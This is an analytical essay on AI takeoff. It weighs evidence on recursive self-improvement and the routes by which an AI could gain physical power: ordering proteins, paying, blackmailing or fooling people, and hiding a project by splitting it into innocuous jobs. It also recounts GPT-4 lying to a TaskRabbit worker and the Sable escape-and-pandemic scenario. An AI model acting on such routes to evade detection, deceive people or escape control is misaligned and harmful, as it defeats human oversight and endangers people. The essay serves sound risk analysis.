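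Defenders also have AI, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects will help them find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux project, whose software runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. For now, though, attackers can use AI more freely, according to the NCSC's Dave Chismon. An attacker can try again after a failed attempt, but a defender who installs a faulty update may stop a hospital's computers from working.

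In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were getting into organizations that had neglected basic precautions. An AI could probably take over many such computers today, but few poorly protected computers have the memory and connections that a leading model needs. The machines that do are expensive, so their owners have good reason to protect them.

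An AI may not need to steal or rent hardware. The company that built it already has far more suitable hardware than the AI could collect from people's homes, and will give it more chips if its work is valuable enough. Slow home connections and better computer security would not prevent this kind of expansion, because it requires no break-in and looks like ordinary business.

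## Judging whether self-improvement would feed on itself

An AI that takes over more hardware gets a one-time speedup. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to help produce the next, without the gains shrinking too quickly. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942.

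### The nuclear pile

A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The key number is *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out, and if it is above one, it grows exponentially. Adding bricks to the pile raises *k*, because a neutron then has more chances to hit an atom before it escapes.

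Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass one between the 56th and 57th layers. His team put in neutron-absorbing rods before finishing layer 57, then pulled one of them out a few inches at a time. After each pull except the last, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. After the last pull, of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

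At that point *k* was 1.0006, so each doubling took about 1,150 rounds of fission, and the speed of growth depended on how long a round lasted. Most neutrons, called "prompt" neutrons, come out immediately. The other 0.6% come out later, when short-lived products of the fission break down. With prompt neutrons alone, *k* was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until the late ones came out. If *k* had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the growth that took Fermi's pile 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

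For an AI, *k* stands for the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can keep improving through quick steps, such as rewriting its software or getting time on more servers, without first building new chip factories. An AI that needs the factories could still improve exponentially, but only as fast as they could be built.

He describes three possibilities:

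- ***k* below one, a "fizzle".** The easy improvements run out and each further gain costs far more work. Suppose the gain grows only with the logarithm of the work. A million units of work then yield a gain of about 14, and adding those 14 units to the million raises the next gain by about 0.00001. Millions of copies of a brilliant scientist would achieve little more than one.
- ***k* slightly above one, a "combustion".** The world economy already behaves like this, because people reinvest what they produce and growth stays roughly exponential. AI would speed growth up gradually, and no single AI would contribute more than a sliver of the total. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
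- **Prompt *k* well above one, an "explosion".** Yudkowsky's evidence is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get to *Homo erectus* from earlier apes. Improving a brain therefore did not become drastically harder along the way. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

Yudkowsky does not offer Fermi's pile as an argument by analogy. Unlike the pile's bricks, an AI might look for a way around an obstacle. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to predict what the pile would do, but nobody understands intelligence that well.

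### From fifty years to five weeks

In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, extra hardware makes the AI ten times as fast, which cuts the time its planned improvements would take from fifty years to five. People could do a lot in five years. The AI can shorten this to weeks only if the early improvements speed up the later ones.

Suppose the plan has a hundred equal steps. At the tenfold speed, the first takes about 18 days.

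| Each step speeds up later steps by | The whole plan takes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years |
| 1% | 3.2 years |
| 10% | 6.6 months |
| 100% | 5 weeks |

In the last row, the first three steps take 32 of the 37 days, so the total depends heavily on the length of the first step. If the AI had to complete a tenth of the plan before it got any faster, that step alone would take six months.

The table also assumes that every step helps as much as the one before. Usually, though, researchers find the easy improvements first.

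### Diminishing returns

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research group Forethought, measure diminishing returns by asking how far output rises when research doubles. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. Suppose also that AIs do all the research, and that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. If one doubling of efficiency takes a time *T*, the next takes

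*T*′ = *T* × 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. When *r* is one, these effects cancel out, and efficiency grows exponentially. When *r* is above one, each doubling comes sooner than the last. When *r* is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the AIs are still improving themselves. Here are the results if the first doubling takes a month.

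| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long as the last | 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | 2 years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 months |

All of these values fall within the range of published estimates. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI figures of 0.8 to 3.5 for several areas of AI, and a Forethought estimate of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The data available in 2025 were therefore not enough to determine whether self-improvement would fizzle out or explode. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software progress alone would accelerate, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

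Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold. In recent years, it has taken about that large an increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) to produce a single jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Three loops and their delays

The equation includes no time for anything except research. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, each with its own delay:

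| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, with the earlier loops running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and print a stock of chips | 75% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 90% |

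They expect AI to take over software research first, since all of it happens on computers and AI companies have plenty of data about their own work. Chip design is harder to automate because specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another and the experiments are physical. They think each successive feedback loop is more likely to lead to an explosion but would take longer to get going.

Software improvements correspond to the prompt neutrons in Fermi's pile, but a three-month delay is slow by the standards of Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*. If every doubling of efficiency required training a new model for three months, ten doublings would take two and a half years, even with a very high *r*. An AI might shorten this by making bigger improvements between training runs or by training smaller models.

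It could also improve the model's later training without changing the basic model. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then teach it to solve problems and follow instructions (post-training), and the second stage can be much quicker to repeat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, the delay in the software loop could be much shorter than three months.

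### Hanson, Thorstad and Benthall

In the 2008 debate, Hanson compared forecasts of an explosion to "hockey-stick" business plans, in which a start-up's sales stay almost flat up to the present and then shoot upward. Founders can easily describe a mechanism that would make sales take off, but few companies' sales actually do.

He also distrusted the concepts behind the forecast. Anyone can invent new abstractions, he argued, so people should test them on familiar cases before using them to predict a distant future. One of his cases was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team came up with many of the ideas behind the personal computer but never got far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that this loop was too weak to count, because the tools helped with a small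 part of the work and did not improve the brains that did the rest. For the same reason, he doubts that economic history is a good guide. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to get a bigger or faster brain.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. By the 2010s, for example, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

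This example is less discouraging than it looks. An eighteenfold increase in research is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of research. Davidson and colleagues report a similar figure for computing power per dollar, although they expect a lower one if only the thinking is counted, without laboratories and equipment. Ideas did get harder to find, but if the researchers had been AIs running on the improved chips, as they would be in an intelligence explosion, research effort would have grown faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

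Thorstad also doubts that doubling an AI's computing power or efficiency doubles its intelligence. The Forethought figures partly support him, since a thousandfold gain in effective compute produces only one jump in ability like that from one GPT generation to the next. Efficiency could therefore explode while ability grows much more steadily. That growth could still be very important, because one such jump can take a program from writing passable paragraphs to passing professional exams.

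Sebastian Benthall (2017) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that better algorithms can make an AI only somewhat more intelligent, because intelligent action depends on prediction, and prediction depends on data and computing power as well as on the algorithm. An AI can't learn how a new drug affects the liver by rewriting its own code if nobody has measured the effect. Benthall concludes that an AI is unlikely to set off an intelligence explosion by changing its software alone.

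That must be true eventually, but it matters how far current software is from the limit. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 4.6 months, so software has not been close to the limit. Benthall's point about data applies more strongly outside software, where an AI may need measurements that nobody has made.

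### Amdahl's law and the supply of experiments

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has become the standard example of a fast takeoff through software. Its forecasters estimate that AI research would go five times as fast with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher, 250 times with a superintelligent AI researcher, and 2,000 times with a general superintelligence. At 250 times the normal speed, a century of research would take about five months.

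Critics called this a bet against Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a job limits the speed of the whole. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI becomes vastly better than people at 190 of them but doesn't help with the other ten, at least 1% of the work still goes at its old speed. Research can then go at most 100 times faster, which rules out the last two milestones.

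Defenders answer that no such activities would be left, because the superhuman researcher is by definition at least as good as the best people at everything the research requires. This is a fair reply to the arithmetic, but such a strict definition makes the milestone harder to reach. AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others, and a company would have to wait until they were good enough at the last few. Amdahl's law is then a reason to expect the milestone later, rather than a limit on progress after it.

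Computing power for experiments is a harder limit to overcome, because it isn't a skill an AI can learn. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and if a thousand times as many researchers share the same chips, each gets a thousandth as much computing power and can't make up the shortage just by thinking faster.

The AIs could choose their experiments better, though. One defender of *AI 2027* guesses that the best researchers at an AI company get about ten times as much out of a given amount of computing power as the typical employee. An AI that was ahead of the best researchers by two such tenfold gaps would get a hundred times as much as they do. The AIs could also test their ideas on very small models, which train quickly, and save large runs for the ideas that work. But the tenfold figure is a guess about people, and extending it so far beyond the human range is a further guess.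 Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods that help a small model don't help a large one.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the research at the leading companies, which gives Hanson's question a closer test than Engelbart's tools.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

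This is good evidence that AI can improve a lot without new chips. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a company may run a great many experiments to find a method that lets its final training run use little computing power.

Kaplan's account leaves open how much of the algorithmic progress comes from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to find out. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI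 was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it by about a fifth.

The estimate depends heavily on the method and the models included. Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

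METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding. He thinks the doubling is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

Progress had accelerated before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around when companies began developing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One new method was apparently enough to nearly double the pace. It therefore matters whether METR is right to attribute the latest acceleration to AI, and that attribution is the least certain part of its findings.

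Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published a version of this measure for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. More computing power, better data and better algorithms can all lower the loss, so we can't tell from the curve how much of the change came from AI researchers. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also does not necessarily mean useful abilities are growing seven times as fast.

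By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

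Amdahl's law would predict this when AI speeds up one part of the work and people still handle the rest. Seven weeks later, though, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. The lab released several models in those seven weeks and may have changed a good deal. AI help may also have been important to many projects while the overall pace stayed on trend. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it contains measurements, while the interview contains an executive's judgment.

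These findings suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, perhaps by a factor of two. They do not yet establish the value of *r*, because a company could speed up a lot when AI takes over its programming and then settle into a faster but steady pace. To show that *r* is above one, researchers would need to see several doublings of efficiency, each quicker than the last, in a company where AI did nearly all the research and the supply of chips hardly grew.

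### How far an AI could get on existing chips

Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before it reached physical limits. That is 43 doublings, or about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chip technology could add about two more jumps. Building more chip factories could also add about two, or up to five if all of the sun's energy could be captured from space.

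Whether an AI could use all of that room depends on *r*. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 1.2, the equation gives about nine months for all 43 doublings. If *r* is 0.8, it gives more than 750 years, and the AI would have reason to seek better chips long before then. Neither figure accounts for training runs and experiments, so nine months is optimistic even for an AI with good returns.

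The first jump, ten doublings of software efficiency, is easier to judge. At the rate Epoch AI measured, it would take almost four years. At twice that rate it would take about two, and if AI took over all the research and returns did not decline, it might take less than one. An AI could therefore plausibly gain the equivalent of one GPT-sized jump in a year or two, using chips that already exist. Making all four jumps that quickly would require *r* to stay above one throughout, and nobody has evidence about returns that far ahead.

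During this time the AI would need electricity and working data centers, but it would not have to build anything. Software is unusual because a computer can both run the experiment and measure the result. The same is true of mathematics and much of computer security. The improved AI could also design better chips and proteins, but it would need a factory or a laboratory to find out whether they worked.

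## Finding a route from the network to physical power

An AI that has improved its own software still runs on computers that people own, power and repair. It can send messages, transfer money and give instructions to machines over a network. To reach the physical-capability threshold, it has to use these abilities to move matter on a large scale.

### The protein route

Yudkowsky described the best-known route in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He was answering the objection that a fast mind is no great threat because it can affect the world only as fast as people will work for it. He imagined a human civilization locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only with mechanical arms that moved a few thousandths of a millimeter a second. The people inside would put all their creativity into building faster arms. Physics allows very fast ones, since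 molecules interact in trillionths of a second or less. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularized molecular nanotechnology, had analyzed molecular arms that would perform more than a million operations a second.

Yudkowsky's route has four steps:

1. The AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs.
2. Commercial laboratories make the proteins, and somebody whom the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled combines them.
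3. The proteins form a primitive molecular factory that takes instructions from outside.
4. That factory builds a better one, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky imagined the whole process taking about a week. In 2013 he placed it after the quick gains from software and servers had run out. The AI would then use nanotechnology to build much faster processors without waiting for chip factories.

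Yudkowsky did not predict that events would go this way, and he warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing. Hanson had raised a similar problem in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, where he identified five key assumptions that separate radical nanotechnology scenarios from conventional ones. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the others, the chance that all five were true would be about a third.

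Yudkowsky argues that an AI blocked on one route would try another, much as a hacker combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer. If four routes were independent and each had a one-in-three chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 80%. But the routes are not really independent, because nearly all of them require the AI to get people's help without alarming them, and an AI that fails at that probably fails on every route.

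### "Whither Manufacturing?"

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this route in December 2008. Yudkowsky had just predicted in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that an AI able to rewrite itself would either stall or improve very quickly. In *Whither Manufacturing?*, Hanson asked where such an AI would get things made.

Hanson wrote that people who talk about "full-scale nanotechnology" tend to picture a refrigerator-sized machine that makes anything its owner asks for. They generalize too much from the personal computer, which moved computing from big shared machines onto people's desks. Manufacturing does not generally tend to become more local. In plants that process bulk materials, output grows with the volume of the equipment, while cost grows more nearly with its surface area, so a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. Small plants have other advantages, such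 as cheaper delivery and more varied products, so the best size depends on many factors.

Hanson also pointed out that manufacturers depend on expensive, intelligent workers and often do not know how they achieve the quality they do. An AI that tried to learn manufacturing by reading would miss this knowledge, because nobody has written it down.

In the comments, Hanson said that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it will be for an AI to build what it needs without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with somewhat more than human social skill could invent a cover story or pay a bribe for nearly anything it wanted to do. He did not think an order for custom proteins from a clever AI would raise suspicion, because most laboratories already bought theirs from outside suppliers.

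Hanson answered that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky asked why. He wrote that ribosomes, the structures in living cells that build proteins, are "reasonably general molecular factories" and can copy themselves. Hanson said he was only highlighting how much intelligence the story required. In that story, a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would already know how to use them to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's combined.

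A ribosome can't copy itself alone, but a living cell can, which is good evidence that small, self-copying factories are physically possible. Hanson's objection, though, was about knowledge. Bacteria have been copying themselves for billions of years without building anything like Drexler's machines, so an AI that started from biology would have to discover most of the route itself. Yudkowsky assumed that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do that in a week, but he did not explain how.

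One reader thought central manufacturing might make secrets easier to keep, because the AI would have to win over the managers of one big shipyard instead of a thousand small ones. Hanson replied that inspectors can watch three shipyards much more easily than thousands, and that a big yard contains more potential whistleblowers. Another reader doubted that the first AI capable of such a leap would be working unnoticed in a basement, because computing power worth several geniuses would be extremely expensive at first, and large organizations would buy it long before anyone could afford it in secret. That prediction has held up well so far, since the strongest models of 2026 belong to a few very large companies.

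### AlphaFold as a test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. When Yudkowsky wrote, nobody could reliably predict the shape from the chain. Some skeptics argued that no AI ever would, because the general problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. Others answered that a designer could avoid the few impossible cases by choosing proteins that are easy to predict.

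Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program largely settled this in 2020, when it predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them, but six years later nobody has molecular nanotechnology.

AlphaFold's success refutes the idea that predicting protein shapes was the main obstacle. The 2013 version of the route can suggest that idea, because it mentions only structure prediction before the AI orders its proteins. The 2008 version also requires the AI to design proteins that fill specific roles in a complex chemical process. AlphaFold did not do that, so an AI that could predict shapes would still have to design proteins that work together.

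Yudkowsky's main claim was about a superintelligence, which would have many abilities besides structure prediction. AlphaFold is a specialized program that can't plan a project or hire anyone, so its failure to produce nanotechnology is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. That failure does suggest that the route contains more hard steps than the short description implied. AlphaFold also made one step easier. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected an AI to solve structure prediction after it had already improved itself a great deal, but an AI built today can use AlphaFold.

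### Proteins and molecular machines in 2026

Protein design has advanced quickly since AlphaFold. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design and the chipmaker Nvidia released a design program called RFD4-Proteina in October 2026. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) reports that it succeeds five to ten times as often as earlier programs on computer benchmarks, and laboratory tests confirmed that its proteins behave as intended. In a few days, one researcher used it to design a pesticide-degrading enzyme that worked many times better than their previous best, which had taken months.

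The institute's director, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's creators. He told Ireland (2026), in *‘I think the only limit is our imagination’*, that researchers were "on the cusp" of designing protein machines that burn fuel to do chosen work at the atomic scale. But he doubted that designers would outdo nature at anything evolution has had a billion years to optimize.

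Molecular factories need moving parts, and the field is weakest at designing movement. Cells contain motor proteins that carry cargo along tracks. *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track* notes that no designed molecular machine has matched natural protein motors in speed, efficiency or the ability to take many steps without falling off. Trossmann and Höcker explain in *Protein engineering* that "clocked" walkers depend on someone supplying chemicals from outside to make them bind, let go and step. Baker's group has built hinge proteins that switch between two shapes under different colors of light. According to Sina's *AI正在重新设计生命，David Baker要用蛋白质造计算机和分子机器* (2026), the group's next goal is to drive the same cycle with chemical fuel and get a protein to walk along a track.

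In the lecture Sina describes, Baker also said that making a kilogram of a designed protein is feasible, but making a thousand tons would be very hard. A factory that copies itself would remove this limit. Until the AI has one, it depends on ordinary suppliers for every batch.

Robots can do some of the chemistry. *A programmable modular robot for the synthesis of molecular machines* (Rauschen, Ayme and colleagues, 2025) describes one that made rotaxanes, molecules in which a ring is threaded onto an axle. The procedure took about 800 steps over 60 hours, or four and a half minutes a step, and produced only enough for analysis. Drexler's molecular arms would perform more than 270 million operations in the time the robot took for one step. Yudkowsky's route therefore begins with equipment that works at human speeds, and becomes fast only if it succeeds.

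### The argument over "diamondoid bacteria"

In Yudkowsky's scenario, proteins are only a first stage. The machines that follow would be made of much stiffer material. He later gave the example of "diamondoid bacteria", tiny devices that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air.

In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale published a detailed critique. Yudkowsky appears to have coined the phrase, but researchers had spent years on the idea behind it. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began working together to build a "nanofactory" by mechanosynthesis, making molecules by mechanically pushing atoms into place. They hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

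Nearly all of the collaboration's published work was theoretical, and there were problems even in theory. In one study, a simulated tool was meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In four out of five attempts with the better of two designs, the atoms came away with the tool, though a later simulation was more favorable. The tools could also stick to each other, a serious problem if a factory needs billions of them.

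The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few poor images of its surface. It then switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. The critic concluded that this line of research was fairly dead and guessed that Drexler-style nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if possible at all.

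Defenders replied that the pace of a small, underfunded human project is a poor guide to what a million superintelligences could do. One defender estimated about a 50% chance that such AIs would develop some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamondoid. Yudkowsky began writing about "covalently bonded" bacteria instead, because the word "diamondoid" made people focus on the lack of a known way to build with diamond. The critic objected that this described nothing new, since all bacteria are full of covalent bonds.

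Without diamond, the machines would also be less precise. Stiff parts would let a machine place each atom exactly where it should go. Softer machines made of proteins work more like living cells, where molecules drift into place, steps sometimes fail and the cell constantly repairs itself. Such machines could still be dangerous, as germs are, but they would be much less suitable for rebuilding industry quickly.

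Research on mechanosynthesis has revived since the critique. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) reports building carbon structures on a silicon surface with control over both the atoms' positions and their bonds. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026) covers both adding and removing material. Freitas and Merkle are among the coauthors. The description "fairly dead" is now out of date, although the surface is still silicon, not diamond.

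Mechanosynthesis is still very far from factory-scale production. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) suggests that it could make something like a cube ten nanometers across relatively quickly. A silicon cube of that size contains about 50,000 atoms, so a single tool placing one atom a second would need 14 hours to build it. The same tool would need nearly 700 trillion years to build a gram of silicon. Self-copying would close this gap, because a machine whose population doubled every day would become a quadrillion machines in 50 days. Nobody has built a self-copying machine from parts placed atom by atom.

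Neither side can confirm or rule out molecular nanotechnology. The critic thought experiments would be the limiting factor because they have their own waiting times. Defenders answered that the AIs could have an obedient nation running laboratories for them. The critic replied that an AI able to keep a nation obedient and quiet would hardly need nanotechnology.

### Hiring and persuading people

Even the protein route depends on someone who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into helping. An AI that can recruit one such person might recruit thousands and need no new science.

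Paying people is the simplest method, since people often work for clients they have never met. In a test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers operated the website for it, so the test shows more about its ability to deceive than its ability to act independently.

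AI has also become good at persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But changing someone's opinion on a tax is much easier than getting them to commit a crime. An AI would do better to find people already willing, or to ask for things that seem harmless.

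Secrecy becomes harder as the project grows. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of realizing something is wrong and reporting it. With ten people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10%. With a hundred it is 63%, and with a thousand a report is nearly certain. The AI could lower the risk by dividing the work into ordinary-looking jobs, so that nobody has anything suspicious to report. That works for making unusual parts, but a large industry whose purpose nobody can explain is harder to disguise.

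A business gives an AI money and a reason to hire people. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the products, set the prices and asked Andon's staff to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models were running the business much better.

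The shop's losses are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do. Its organization is more informative because it required no new technology. The AI made the decisions and people did the physical work. A larger company could work the same way, with human directors signing the contracts. It would also have bank accounts, tax filings and employees that investigators could trace if they had a reason to look.

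### Taking over existing machines

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, roughly one for every 750 workers in the world. Most repeat a few programmed movements in one place. An AI that broke into a car plant's network could change what the welding robots weld, but it couldn't use them to fetch steel, repair a pump or build a different kind of factory.

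General-purpose robots would be far more useful to it. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding during an 11-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They operated for about 1,250 hours, loading about 72 parts an hour. The robots did real factory work, but only a single repetitive task in a building that people kept running.

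Better software could make existing robots more capable without new hardware, and an AI's fast self-improvement would directly help produce it. A robot that can now do one job might learn a hundred, but it could still work in only one place at a time, so robots would remain scarce until factories had built many more. For now, most of the physical labor an AI could direct is human.

An AI crosses the physical-capability threshold when its physical power no longer depends on people's consent. A company with 10,000 employees can do a great deal, but the employees can walk out, and a court can freeze its accounts. An AI that works through people has crossed the threshold only if they can no longer stop it, for example because it has enough machines to replace them or because they would not survive without its help.

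### The scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a story of this kind. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, then earns and steals money. People do physical work for it, many of them without knowing who their employer is. A disease it engineered then spreads around the world. The survivors depend on AI to develop treatments, so they give it more computing power, and they build robots to replace lost workers. Sable acquires the most advanced molecular technology only near the end.

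The order of events is almost the reverse of the 2008 scenario. Sable first gains influence over industry through people, and nanotechnology comes later. Doubts about diamond therefore weaken this story much less, and the outcome would be nearly as bad for humanity even if molecular nanotechnology turned out to be impossible. This route is slower, though, since building robots and replacing a workforce takes far longer than a week.

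Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow their story. They compare the situation to playing a strong chess program, where a player can be confident of losing without being able to predict the program's moves. The comparison is reasonable when both sides start with equal pieces. But even the best program loses if it starts with too few, and an AI on a network starts with no factories, land or hands of its own.

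Intelligence could make up for some of that disadvantage, but nobody knows how much. In the book, Sable also benefits because people do not know they are in a contest. They give it computers and robots because they need its help, and for much of the story they could still refuse if they understood what it was doing.

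## Measuring the wait for experiments, machines and permission

An AI that works through people, suppliers and other people's machines has to wait for all of them. In 2013 Yudkowsky noted that some laboratories promised to deliver custom proteins within 72 hours. At that speed, the week in his 2008 story leaves time for two orders, so the AI gets one more try if the first batch doesn't work. Whether that is enough depends on how many experiments it needs, how long each one takes and how many have to wait for the results of others.

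### Fast thought and slow hands

Yudkowsky's 2013 report argues both sides of this problem in several rounds, starting with the objection that fast thinking is of little use without fast ways to observe and handle things. Sensors and robot arms have improved more slowly than computers. If both trends continued, AI researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for clumsy robotic hands to finish an experiment.

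Particle physicists, who depend on accelerators, are already in this position. Astronomers have to share a few costly telescopes, and Yudkowsky writes that doubling the speed of their thinking would only make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Mathematics is free of such delays, and he wonders whether this has let mathematicians go deeper than anyone else, so that no achievement outside the field compares with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He leaves the question open.

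His reply to the objection is that instruments are slow partly because nobody has needed faster ones. Nobody can speed up a human researcher's brain, so a much faster robot arm would sit idle most of the time. If the arms were holding everything else back, investors would fund better ones. As evidence, he points out that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which means they must be limited more by researchers' time than by equipment. Observatories and accelerators, by contrast, schedule every minute.

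The closed laboratories are good evidence of spare capacity, but the amount is limited. A week has 168 hours, so a laboratory that works 50 of them could do at most 3.4 times as much by never closing. The gain would be smaller where experiments already run overnight, such as those that leave bacteria growing in an incubator. Some laboratories now have no spare hours left. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes machines that work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies.

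Yudkowsky then counters his own reply by pointing out that better sensors and robot arms take much longer to build than software takes to rewrite. Building them could act like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile.

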